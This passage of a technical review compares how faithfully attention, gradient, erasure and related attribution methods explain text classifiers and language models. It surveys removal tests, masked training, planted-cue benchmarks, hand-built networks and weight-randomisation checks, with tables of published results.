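| Data | LSTM, attention | LSTM, gradient norm | LSTM, gradient×input | LSTM, integrated gradients | RoBERTa, gradient norm | RoBERTa, gradient×input | RoBERTa, integrated gradients |
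|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 18.6 | 32.9 |
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 53.4 | 26.1 |
| bAbI-3 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 |

No method is best in every case. Integrated gradients lead on the film reviews but do badly on bAbI-3 and the diabetes records, despite taking about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient. The margins of error are wide on some tasks, such as the diabetes records, where the interval for gradient×input with RoBERTa runs from about 24 to 77. Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, and that nobody can recommend one of these methods in general.

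These results cast some doubt on the 2019 argument, which used gradient×input (without its sign) to judge attention in this kind of LSTM. Attention scored higher than gradient×input on six of the eight tasks in this test, though some of the differences are within the margins of error. On SNLI, masking the words that gradient×input ranked highest did less harm than masking random words.

Leakage may account for part of the SNLI result. The scores explain the correct label, so the pattern of masks can reveal it. If a method masks "bad" in negative reviews because it supports "negative", then "bad" remains only in positive reviews, and a retrained model can learn that "bad" means "positive". Madsen and colleagues say that leakage can make a method look less faithful than it is, but not more. Signed scores should be more vulnerable because they single out words that support the correct label,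 and only the two signed methods failed on SNLI. But both did well there with RoBERTa, so leakage cannot be the whole explanation.

The largest falls in performance tended to come after masking the first 10% or 20% of tokens. Beyond that point the rankings were noisy, which supports the suspicion that Kendall's τ over a whole text gives too much weight to the order of unimportant words.

A more basic drawback of retraining is that the original model never reads the altered texts. A fall in accuracy shows that the masked words contained information that a new model could not get from the remaining words. A dictionary of sentiment terms would therefore do well on the test, since masking its words throughout the data would harm any new sentiment classifier. Recursive ROAR connects the scores more closely to a model because each round uses the most recently trained one, but the final curve combines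 explanations of about ten different models. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their test measures how faithful a method is for an architecture, not for one trained model. A developer who has to explain a deployed model's decision needs to know how faithful the method is for that model.

The test also takes too much compute to use on large models, since ten masking levels with five runs each require about 50 trainings for every combination of method, dataset and architecture.

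### Substituting words from a language model

An alternative is to replace words with others that fit the context, so that the altered text still reads naturally. Input marginalisation, a method from 2020, does this for leave-one-out scores. It uses BERT to propose substitutes for a word, runs the classifier on each version and averages the outputs, weighted by how probable each substitute is.

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) examined input marginalisation in *Double Trouble*. The original evidence for the method came from a deletion test that favoured it, because both used BERT to fill the gaps. Pham and colleagues found a similar bias in comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Across six metrics and three datasets, they found no evidence that input marginalisation was better than plain leave-one-out. One reason was that deleting a single word only slightly reduced a classifier's accuracy, which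 left little accuracy for BERT's substitutes to recover. More natural samples did improve LIME, which removes many words at once, on several versions of ROAR.

They also found that words BERT could easily predict got scores near zero, whatever their importance to the classifier. The attribution score that Shilpika and colleagues propose for language models makes the reason easy to see. If $r$ is the model's response to prompt $p$, the score of the token at position $t$ is

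$$A_t = \log\frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_w B(w)\,P(r \mid p_{t \to w})}$$

Here $p_{t \to w}$ is the prompt with token $w$ at position $t$, and $B(w)$ is the probability of $w$ at that position given the rest of the prompt. A language model normally predicts only the next token, so Shilpika and colleagues use Bayes' rule to get $B(w)$. They multiply the probability of $w$ after the preceding tokens by the probability of the following tokens given $w$, and divide by the sum of these products over the whole vocabulary.

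The sum in the denominator includes the original token $p_t$, which contributes $B(p_t)\,P(r \mid p)$. The denominator is therefore at least that large, and

$$A_t \le -\log B(p_t)$$

In the phrase "a complete waste of time", the other words make "waste" almost certain. If its probability is 0.99, its score cannot exceed 0.01, even if any other word in its place would make the response impossible.

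Shilpika and colleagues regard low scores for predictable tokens as a sign that a model has learned the patterns of its training texts well. In their experiments with eight small models, tokens with scores near zero mostly had few plausible replacements, except in the older GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. Pham and colleagues treat such low scores as a fault. Which view is right depends on what one wants to know. The score correctly measures how much information a token adds to the rest of the prompt. But if a model relies on "waste" and ignores "complete" and "of time", the score will mislead someone who wants to know which words the model relied on.

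Replacing the highlighted words causes a related problem in removal tests. If the replacement is usually the original word, the output hardly changes and comprehensiveness is low. Forbidding the original word avoids this, but the new word may push the output in a different direction, as replacing "disaster" with "delight" would.

### Training with masked inputs

Hase, Xie and Bansal propose changing the model's training instead of the test. They train it on texts with missing words as well as on whole texts, so that it learns to respond to both. On six text-classification datasets, they compared LIME, integrated gradients and other methods with searches for the words that score best on the removal metrics. Only their own parallel local search consistently beat random search. It exceeded the next best method by up to 5.4 points on sufficiency and 17 on comprehensiveness. Since it optimises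 the metrics directly, its success also illustrates Zhou and Shah's point.

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) developed the idea by including masking in the fine-tuning of pretrained models on 16 datasets. They used statistical tests to check that masked texts were no longer out of distribution, then compared nine attribution methods. The methods that use masking became consistently more faithful by the removal metric. This is encouraging for word erasure, because its scores no longer depend on how a model reacts to an unfamiliar symbol. Part of the advantage is still circular, since the methods and the metric both mask tokens.

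A model trained with masks may rely on different words from one trained without them. If a mask might hide "dull" in any training text, training encourages the model to use "tedious" as well. Dropout had a similar effect in Li and colleagues' networks. A good removal score for the mask-trained model is therefore weak evidence about the model trained without masks, even if both have the same accuracy. This objection does not apply if the developer deploys the mask-trained model, because that is the model tested. Deploying it seems the best of the repairs for someone who can choose how to train, but it does not help an auditor who has to explain a finished model.

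### How the amount of retained text distorts comparisons

Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, tried to reduce the damage without retraining. The standard comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests use a top-$k$ cutoff to choose which tokens to remove. Zhao and Shan instead remove tokens at random, with probabilities set by their attribution scores. If token $i$ has a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1, the sufficiency test keeps its embedding with probability $s_i$ and otherwise replaces it with zeros. The comprehensiveness test keeps it with probability $1 - s_i$.

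They measure how far the probabilities for the next token move, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Let $\Delta_0$ be the distance after zeroing the whole text, $\Delta_{\text{keep}}$ the distance in the sufficiency test and $\Delta_{\text{remove}}$ the distance in the comprehensiveness test. The scores are

$$\text{soft sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}$$

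Unlike ordinary sufficiency, soft sufficiency is better when it is higher.

Huang and Chan found a confound in these scores. A method that assigns tokens larger scores on average keeps more of the text in the sufficiency test, so the model behaves more as it did on the full text. Suppose one method gives four tokens scores of 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and another gives their square roots, about 0.89, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.45. Both rank the tokens identically, but the first keeps 1.4 tokens on average and the second 2.2.

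The effect was large in practice. The table gives Huang and Chan's results with the original metrics for Llama-3.1-8B, an openly released language model, on IMDb reviews. Grad-ELLM, their own method, combines gradients with attention. Value zeroing is an erasure method that zeroes token representations and measures the resulting change.

| Method | Average number of words kept | Soft sufficiency | Soft comprehensiveness |
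|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Gradient×input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Last-layer attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |

Random scores beat every method except Grad-ELLM on sufficiency, apparently because they kept about four times as many words as the gradient methods. Value zeroing came last on sufficiency and kept the fewest words.

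Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each method so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

In the example with four tokens, $\alpha = 2$ turns the square roots back into the original scores, and the two methods get the same result. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve. The correction makes the amount of text equal, but the altered input still contains zeroed embeddings. They accept that this input may differ from natural text.

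### Scores on large language models

Huang and Chan controlled the amount of text when they tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and a compressed version of Llama-3.1-70B. Their five datasets were two sets of film reviews, yes-or-no questions about a passage, questions about stories, and the openings of Wikipedia biographies. The table shows the 70B model's averages across all five. Higher is better in both columns.

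| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.510 | 0.377 |
| Gradient | 0.603 | 0.385 |
| Gradient×input | 0.595 | 0.372 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.601 | 0.366 |
| Value zeroing | 0.593 | 0.378 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.619 | 0.416 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.593 | 0.420 |

Every method beats random scores on sufficiency, so the words they select help preserve the output. On comprehensiveness, the gradient methods and value zeroing barely differ from random scores, and gradient×input is slightly below them. One possible reason is redundancy, which makes an answer easier to preserve than to destroy. Sufficiency also separated the methods from random scores more reliably than comprehensiveness did in the two smaller models. Most of the advantage appeared only when the test kept more than half of the text. Huang and Chan could not tell whether this is because models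 need the surrounding context or because the methods misorder the top words.

Grad-ELLM's lead on comprehensiveness comes partly from tuning. For each dataset and model, Huang and Chan chose the number of layers it combines from five options, using the same metrics they then used to compare it with other methods. They mostly ran the other methods with default settings.

They also ran ordinary removal tests on the two smaller models, removing 5% of the tokens at a time and recording how often the answer flipped. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average area under the curve was 0.286 for value zeroing, 0.276 for attention, 0.265 for gradient×input, 0.246 for the plain gradient and 0.231 for random order. With Mistral-7B, attention scored highest at 0.302, ahead of value zeroing at 0.283 and gradient×input at 0.260. Erasure thus has a modest advantage over gradients on these tests, as one would expect,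 since the tests themselves erase tokens. Value zeroing was also much slower, taking 45 seconds per review on Llama-3.1-8B compared with 0.6 for gradient×input.

In another version of the soft test, Huang and Chan held the attention weights at their original values while zeroing embeddings. Gradient, gradient×input and DeepLIFT scores then did well on sufficiency in both smaller models, and several methods consistently beat raw attention. This version is closer to what Jain and Wallace's gradients measure, but both leave out changes in attention.

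Jantsch and colleagues report a worse result for plain gradients. They zeroed the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens and recorded the probability of the correct next token, then repeated the test with all the other tokens zeroed instead. Their total score is the area under the second curve minus the area under the first, so it combines sufficiency with comprehensiveness. The tasks were completing factual statements, answering questions from a paragraph (SQuAD) and classifying film reviews. Their own method, layer-wise target propagation, passes the direction that favours the correct token backwards through a simplified version of the network.

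| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, facts | Llama-3.1-8B, SQuAD | Llama-3.1-8B, IMDb | Mistral-7B, SQuAD | Qwen3-4B, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 | −3.6 | −22.3 |
| Gradient×input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 | 47.3 | 8.6 |
| Average attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 | 55.2 | 79.9 |
| Layer-wise target propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 | 62.9 | 81.9 |

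The plain gradient does better than random only on the factual statements. On SQuAD, Qwen3-4B retained the correct answer better without the gradient's top tokens than with only those tokens. Jantsch and colleagues obtained similar results on factual statements with the larger Qwen2.5-32B, with scores of 7.2 for the gradient, 5.4 for gradient×input and 9.8 for random order.

Gradient×input's poor results are more informative than the plain gradient's, because gradient×input is meant to estimate the effect of zeroing a word. In three of the five columns, it is within a point of random order. Either the estimate is inaccurate over the distance from an embedding to zero, or the effects of removing single tokens do not add up when many are removed together. A leave-one-out baseline would separate these explanations, since it measures each token's effect exactly, but Jantsch and colleagues did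 not include one for input tokens. Integrated gradients, which follow the whole path to zero, do much better on most of these tasks, which supports the first explanation.

Attention beats all three gradient methods in every column. SQuAD may suit attention because the answer is usually a short span in the paragraph, which the model can copy by attending to it. Even so, if we accept removal tests as the measure of faithfulness, the gradient methods are a poor standard for judging attention in these models. The evidence is limited because the results come from a single run and the test zeroes embeddings, which Jantsch and colleagues concede may produce artefacts.

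Shilpika and colleagues compared erasure and gradient×input directly, along with LIME, ReAGent and a gradient version of SHAP. They used six models, from GPT-2 to Qwen3-1.7B, and measured infidelity, comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the fall in the response's probability as they removed top-ranked tokens. They report that their own method was the best or close to it in most cases. The experiment covers only seven prompts, too few to settle whether erasure or gradients do better in general. Their deletion test replaces tokens with others, as their method does, so it may favour that method in the way Pham and colleagues described.

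Comparisons between models need a further correction, because models differ in how far their outputs can fall. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, rescale each score by the lowest and highest values that any ordering of the words could achieve for that model and text:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

Suppose a method scores 0.25 on a model whose possible scores run from 0.10 to 0.30, and 0.45 on a model whose possible scores run from 0.20 to 0.90. Normalising each score to its model's range gives 0.75 for the first and 0.36 for the second. The method then appears more faithful to the first model, although its raw score is higher on the second. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues found that normalising could radically change earlier comparisons between models.

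For a single text and model, normalising does not change the ranking of the methods, so a method that scores worse than random removal will still do so afterwards. Finding the upper and lower limits also requires a search, like Zhou and Shah's, over the orders in which words can be removed. If the order that sets the upper limit gets its score because the removals garble the text, a faithful method will fall short of that limit for a reason unrelated to faithfulness.

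## Planted cues: tests where the right answer is known

An attribution can fail a removal test because it picked the wrong words or because the shortened text confused the model. Nobody can tell which without knowing what the model used. Experimenters can find out by planting a cue. They add a feature to the training data so that a model can succeed only by using it, confirm from the model's accuracy that it does, and then check whether an attribution method ranks that feature first. The grey squares in Ross and colleagues' Decoy MNIST were a cue of this kind. Sarpong and Commey point out that planted cues provide a controlled record of what a model relies on, which human annotations of important words cannot provide.

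### How accuracy can prove reliance

A model may ignore a cue that perfectly predicts the label. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier test with pictures of dogs and birds, in which each animal always had its own kind of background. The test's designers expected a correct attribution to highlight the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a model trained on these pictures could classify accurately from either the background or the animal alone, so the right answer was unknown.

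Their solution is to make the original features less useful. They keep each example's label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then add a cue that matches the new label. With two classes, a model that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of at most

$$p^* = \max(r,\ 1-r)$$

With $r = 0.5$ the original features are worthless, and any accuracy above 50% must come from the cue or from luck. The probability that luck produces an accuracy of $p$ or more on $N$ test examples is at most

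$$\sum_{n=\lfloor pN\rfloor}^{N}\binom{N}{n}(p^*)^n(1-p^*)^{N-n}$$

For 95% accuracy on 200 test images with $p^* = 0.5$, this is about $10^{-44}$.

Zhou and colleagues applied the procedure to photographs of similar bird species, with cues such as a watermark, blurring or a change of brightness. They trained 100 models and kept the 70 or so that exceeded 95% accuracy. They measured how much of the attribution fell in the area where the cue could appear, which should have been nearly all of it. None of the five methods they tested, which included plain gradients, came consistently close to 100%. SHAP did best, averaging 69% in an area covering 40% of the image, and LIME did worst, with 49%.

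The area counted as correct for an attribution has to include places where a cue is missing. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. A model could classify an image as negative because the top edge is empty, and an attribution that highlights the empty edge would be correct. Zhou and colleagues say that earlier tests could wrongly reject such attributions.

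On text, they tested attention but not gradients or erasure. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative. The model reached over 97% accuracy, so it must have used the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. This is evidence against attention as an explanation, and unlike the 2019 argument, it does not use gradient or erasure scores as the standard.

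### Invented tokens in text classifiers

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted cues in short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments. They added invented tokens to the vocabulary, including two markers, #0 and #1. In the simplest version, a text's marker gives its label. In the "token in context" version, the marker gives the label only if another special token is also present. In the "ordered pair" version, both markers are present and the first one gives the label. Real data also contains cues made of several words. Sentiment classifiers trained on long film reviews learn to largely ignore the rest of a review when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", although "3" alone doesn't indicate the sentiment.

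The training data consisted of an ordinary dataset plus 20% more examples, which were copies of existing texts with the cue inserted at random positions and the label set by the cue, whatever the text said. For two-token cues, some ordinary texts also contained a single inserted token from the cue and kept their original labels, so that one token alone was not informative.

The trained models classified at least 99.7% of new texts with the cue correctly, while models trained on the original data got 50%. This nearly proves that the trained models relied on the cue in each individual text, because the label is unrelated to the rest of the text and a model that didn't use the cue would be wrong half the time. An accuracy of 99.7% therefore means the model didn't use the cue in only about 0.6% of texts. On ordinary texts, the models lost at most 0.6 percentage points of accuracy on average,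 so they could still do the original task.

Bastings and colleagues then counted how many of the cue's tokens each method ranked at the top, checking the top token for the single marker and the top two for the other cues. The table shows the proportion found in short film reviews. Integrated gradients use an unknown-word baseline for the LSTM and a mask baseline for BERT, and LIME uses 3,000 altered copies.

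| Method | LSTM, single | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered | BERT, single | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient×input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

Of the two simplest gradient scores, gradient×input works well on the LSTM and badly on BERT, while the gradient norm is almost perfect on BERT but finds only about half of a two-token cue in the LSTM. The results also depend on the cue. On long film reviews, gradient×input found all the single-marker cues in the LSTM but only 35% of the tokens in the context cue, so a test with single markers alone would have overstated its reliability.

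Bastings and colleagues suspect that gradients are less noisy in BERT because of its residual connections, which carry information past each layer unchanged. Gradient×input may fail on BERT because the model begins by rescaling every token's vector to a standard size. Shrinking the vector before this step leaves the output unchanged, so if the software computes the gradient there, gradient×input is close to zero however important the token is. This would also fit their finding that, on BERT, integrated gradients from an all-zero baseline got exactly the same figures as gradient×input for every dataset and cue.

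Small choices in the calculation had large effects. Averaging the gradient's components instead of taking its length lets positive and negative components cancel, and on BERT this lowered the score for single markers from 0.99 to about 0.4. On BERT's context cue, LIME scored 0.88 when it replaced missing words with the unknown-word token and 0.62 when it used the mask token. Bastings and colleagues think the scores differed because fine-tuning had included unknown-word tokens but no masks. The experiment did not include leave-one-out scores, and all its results come from single training runs.

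Bastings and colleagues repeated the test with cues that always contradicted the review's original label, because a model might predict the label without the cue when the review itself points to the same label. The results were very similar.

### Hybrid documents and verb agreement

In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) tested gradients and erasure without changing the training data. They trained classifiers on newsgroup posts and Yelp reviews, then shuffled the sentences of the test texts and joined them ten at a time. If a classifier labels such a hybrid "electronics", the word with the highest score for that label should come from a sentence about electronics.

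Their second test used networks that read the start of a sentence and predict whether the next verb is singular or plural. In "the link provided by the editor above", an explanation should rank "link" highest, since it is the subject of the next verb, "encourages", rather than the nearer noun "editor".

The table gives the proportion of texts in which each method's top word was in the right place. Among the erasure methods, "deletion" removes the word, "zero vector" replaces its embedding with zeros, and "seven-word deletion" removes each seven-word stretch containing the word in turn and averages the changes. LIMSSE, a method related to LIME, fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on extracts of up to six words. The convolutional network (CNN) combines the strongest signals from short stretches of text.

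| Method | Yelp, LSTM | Newsgroups, LSTM | Newsgroups, CNN | Verb agreement, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Gradient norm | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Gradient×input | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Deletion | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Zero vector | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Seven-word deletion | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
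| LRP | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| LIMSSE | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.67 |

On the LSTM's hybrid documents, the gradient norm does little or no better than choosing a word at random. The norm has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish words that support a label from words that count against it, and hybrid documents contain many of both. On verb agreement, it does slightly worse than always choosing the word just before the verb, a baseline that is right 66% of the time. Gradient×input does much better in every column. Jain and Wallace used gradient×input on LSTMs but dropped the sign, which loses some of its advantage in these figures.

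How well erasure works depends on how many words are removed at a time. On newsgroup posts, deleting seven works much better than deleting one, because several neighbouring words may carry the same information and removing one makes little difference. For verb agreement, where a single noun usually determines the answer, deleting one word works better than deleting seven, and replacing the noun with a zero vector works better than deleting it. Poerner and colleagues suggest that a placeholder disturbs the sentence's grammar less than a deletion does. Choosing the right number of words requires some idea of how the model uses the text, which is what the attribution was supposed to reveal.

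The right answer is less certain in these tests than in those with invented tokens. A positive review can contain a negative sentence, and in "few if any events in history", "few" is a good sign of a plural verb even though it is not the subject. Poerner and colleagues accept that this makes the absolute figures unreliable but argue that comparisons between methods are still valid. This is reasonable if the exceptions affect every method equally, but they may not, because a method that correctly picks "few" scores lower than one that picks "events" for no good reason.

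Developers most need explanations when a model is wrong. When the LSTM predicted the wrong number (singular or plural) for the verb, the sentence should have contained a misleading noun with that number. Gradient×input and zero-vector erasure each gave such a noun the top score in 46% of these cases. When the prediction was correct, they gave the top score to a noun of the predicted number 81% and 89% of the time, respectively. Part of this drop comes from the test itself, since a randomly chosen word would pass 12% of the time for wrong predictions and 33% of the time for correct ones.

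### Actor names in GPT-2

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a cue that was closer to those that occur by accident than an invented token that always predicts the label. They trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews in which they had replaced some actors' names, so that one name appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. When the cue was in 0.3% of the training reviews, putting the name from the negative reviews into positive test reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%. Even when the cue was in 0.1% of reviews and matched the right label only 80% of the time, accuracy on reviews with a contradictory name fell by 4 percentage points.

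They traced the effect inside the model with a form of activation patching. A few attention heads in the late layers attended to the planted name and pushed the output towards its label. Switching those heads off reduced the average accuracy loss from 30 points to 6. This is further evidence that the model relied on the name, and it does not rest only on comparing outputs on edited reviews.

Eshuijs and colleagues took 1,000 positive reviews and scored the name in each one twice, once with the planted bad actor's name and once with a random name. A useful attribution method should give the planted name clearly higher scores. Integrated gradients separated the two sets of scores less well than both LIME and Eshuijs and colleagues' own method, which adds up what the relevant attention heads take from each token. Their method has an advantage on this test because they designed it after finding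 that these heads carry the cue. They did not test plain gradients or leave-one-out scores.

A realistic cue also makes the right answer less certain. The bad actor's name changed the model's decision on some positive reviews, but the model still classified most of them correctly. In some of the correctly classified reviews, the name may have mattered little, so a low score for it would be accurate but would still count against the method. GPT-2, released in 2019, is tiny by current standards, so the experiment does not show how well these methods would work on a large model.

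### Networks with a known mechanism

Accuracy can show that a model needs a cue but not how it processes the text, so some researchers set a network's weights themselves. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, built LSTMs by hand to solve small tasks on strings of letters. One network decides whether a string has more a's than b's by keeping a counter, adding a fixed amount for each "a" and subtracting it for each "b". When zero-vector erasure, gradient×input and integrated gradients explain the answer "true", they sensibly give "a" positive scores and "b" negative ones. When they explain "false", every score is zero, because the network gives "false" a constant logit and answers "true" only if the logit for "true" is higher.

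In another puzzle, the task is to decide whether a string contains an "a" with a "b" somewhere after it, or one of three other such pairs. In "aacb", Hao expects both a's and the "b" to get credit, although either "a" would be enough without the other, so a correct erasure score can be zero for both. Hao built two networks for this puzzle, one with counters and one that passes through a fixed set of states. Both solve it perfectly, but their heat maps differ. All five methods, including plain gradients and LRP, produced some heat maps that Hao counts as wrong.

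In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that planting cues in data alone is not enough, because a trained network may ignore some of them. One of their trained networks reached perfect accuracy using the informative objects near the edge of the picture and ignoring those in the centre. They therefore set the weights of image classifiers by hand to count the pixels of certain colours and name the most common colour, so they knew that every coloured pixel counted equally. Integrated gradients and erasure identified these pixels well enough to pass the test when the baseline was the true background colour, a very dark grey. Both failed when the baseline was black, a common default that is nearly the same shade.

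Their networks can also be used to check removal tests. In one version, the network responds arbitrarily to colours it was not designed for, which imitates how a trained model behaves on out-of-distribution inputs. Zhang and colleagues ranked the attribution methods with three kinds of perturbation test and compared each ranking with the true ranking. The table shows the rank correlations.

| Test | Without arbitrary responses | With arbitrary responses |
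|---|---|---|
| Inserting pixels | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deleting pixels | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Comparing summed scores with output changes | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The pixel-insertion test became useless, while the other two got worse but remained informative. This is direct evidence for the out-of-distribution objection to removal tests, although the size of the effect depends on how strongly the designers made the network misbehave.

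For transformers, *Tracr* (2023) turns short readable programs into weights, so researchers know exactly which algorithm the network runs. Most of these weights are zero, unlike those of trained models, and nobody is likely to write a full language model this way. In *InterpBench* (2024), Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues made more realistic networks by training new transformers to follow such programs. During training, they used activation patching and rewarded the network when its output changed as the program's would. They also patched components with no role in the program and penalised any change in the output. The collection has 86 transformers, and the published comparison used 16 of them.

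The benchmark from Gupta and colleagues tests methods that score connections between internal components rather than words, but the results bear on gradients. Plain gradient estimates of the effect of replacing a component did poorly, while a version based on integrated gradients rivalled ACDC, which tests connections by actually replacing activations. The benchmark defines a component's role by the effect of replacing it, so methods that replace components share its definition of importance. But the plain gradient method estimates that same effect, so a different definition of importance doesn't explain its poor result.

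### From planted cues to natural text

Planted cues test claim (c), that the scores show which words a model relied on, more directly than removal tests do. They do not test claim (b), that the scores predict the effect of changing the input, because a method passes by ranking the cue first, even if its scores are far from the real effect of deleting the cue.

The test is sharpest when the cue is least natural. Zhou and colleagues calculated what share of the credit the cue should get as the original features become more useful. They used Shapley values, the averaging rule behind SHAP, and for a perfectly accurate model the share is at least

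$$1.5 - r$$

With random labels ($r = 0.5$), the cue's correct share of the credit is 1. With $r = 0.7$, it is at least 0.8. With the original labels ($r = 1$), any share from 0.5 to 1 is acceptable. These limits depend on how credit is defined. The correct share is exact only when nothing else in the text helps predict the label.

Methods that examine one word at a time are well suited to finding a single strong token that is enough by itself. In an ordinary review, however, a model may draw on a dozen words, some repeating each other and others changing each other's meaning. The LSTM's results on two-token cues suggest that performance can fall quickly when words have to be read together. A high score on planted tokens is therefore closer to an upper limit on performance on natural text than to an estimate of it.

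The usual reply is that such a test can still eliminate methods, because a method that misses an obvious cue should not be trusted with subtle ones. Zhang and colleagues take this position, and say that passing their test does not make a method faithful in general. A failed test does refute the claim that a method works on every model. Bastings and colleagues found that the gradient norm failed with the LSTM and gradient×input failed with BERT. Neither failure rules out the method for the other model, so a developer would have to repeat the test on the architecture in use.

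Elimination also assumes that the planted cue is easier to find than a natural one. That is doubtful for an invented token, because the model learns its embedding from scratch and only from the altered examples. Gradient×input multiplies the gradient by this embedding, so if the embedding is unusually small, the method could give a low score to a token that the model depends on, while still giving reasonable scores to familiar words with larger embeddings. Real names, such as those that Eshuijs and colleagues planted, avoid this problem because the model already has well-trained embeddings for them.

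## Randomised models, shortened inputs and small changes

Researchers can test an attribution method on an ordinary model, without knowing which words the model used, if they can say how faithful scores should behave when the model or its input changes. For instance, scores should change when someone scrambles the model's weights, because the scrambled model no longer makes the same decisions. Every such expectation depends on an assumption of the kind that Jacovi and Goldberg identified, and most disputes about these tests are about that assumption.

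### Scrambling the weights of image classifiers

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) asked in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* whether heat maps for images depend on the model at all. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, traces the outline of a bird without using any model. Its output looked strikingly similar to some of the heat maps researchers were using as explanations.

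In the weight test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down until all the weights were random. For Inception v3, a classifier of photographs, this took 17 steps. They compared the heat map after each step with the original. In the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network can only guess on new images, so if its heat maps match those of a normally trained network, the maps can't reflect what the normal network learned about how images relate to labels.

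Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values during the backward pass, gave almost the same heat maps however the weights were changed. For gradient×input and integrated gradients, the rank correlation between the signed scores and the originals fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Taking absolute values preserved much of the similarity, and the bird was still visible after several steps.

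The bird remains visible because both methods multiply by the input. On images they do this pixel by pixel, so a pixel with the value zero scores zero under any weights. The effect should be weaker on text, where gradient×input adds up the products over the whole embedding, but it doesn't vanish. If the components of the gradient are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, the score of a word with embedding $e_t$ has standard deviation

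$$s\,\lVert e_t \rVert_2$$

Words with long embeddings therefore tend to get large unsigned scores from any network that uses those embeddings. In the toy classifier's vocabulary, the embedding of "dull" is five times as long as that of "a", so its typical unsigned score would be five times as large even with random gradients. Jain and Wallace used unsigned gradient×input, the version that did worse on images.

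Passing the randomisation test is only weak evidence in favour of plain gradients. In a linear model, the gradient is the weight vector, so new weights give a new gradient. Leave-one-out scores are differences between outputs, so they normally change when the outputs do. Attention weights also change once the randomisation reaches the layers that compute them. The test can expose a method like guided backpropagation, which departs from the true gradient, but it is little help in choosing between attention, gradients and erasure.

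### Text classifiers with different random starts

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, ran similar tests on text. They used four pretrained transformers (BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each) and four datasets: financial headlines, short film reviews, long film reviews, and biographies labelled by profession. For each of the 16 combinations, they trained two classifiers that differed only in the random starting weights of the layers above the transformer. The two gave the same answer on 88% to 98% of the test texts. The researchers made a third, "untrained" classifier by randomising the first one's top layers again, which removed most of its accuracy in nearly every case.

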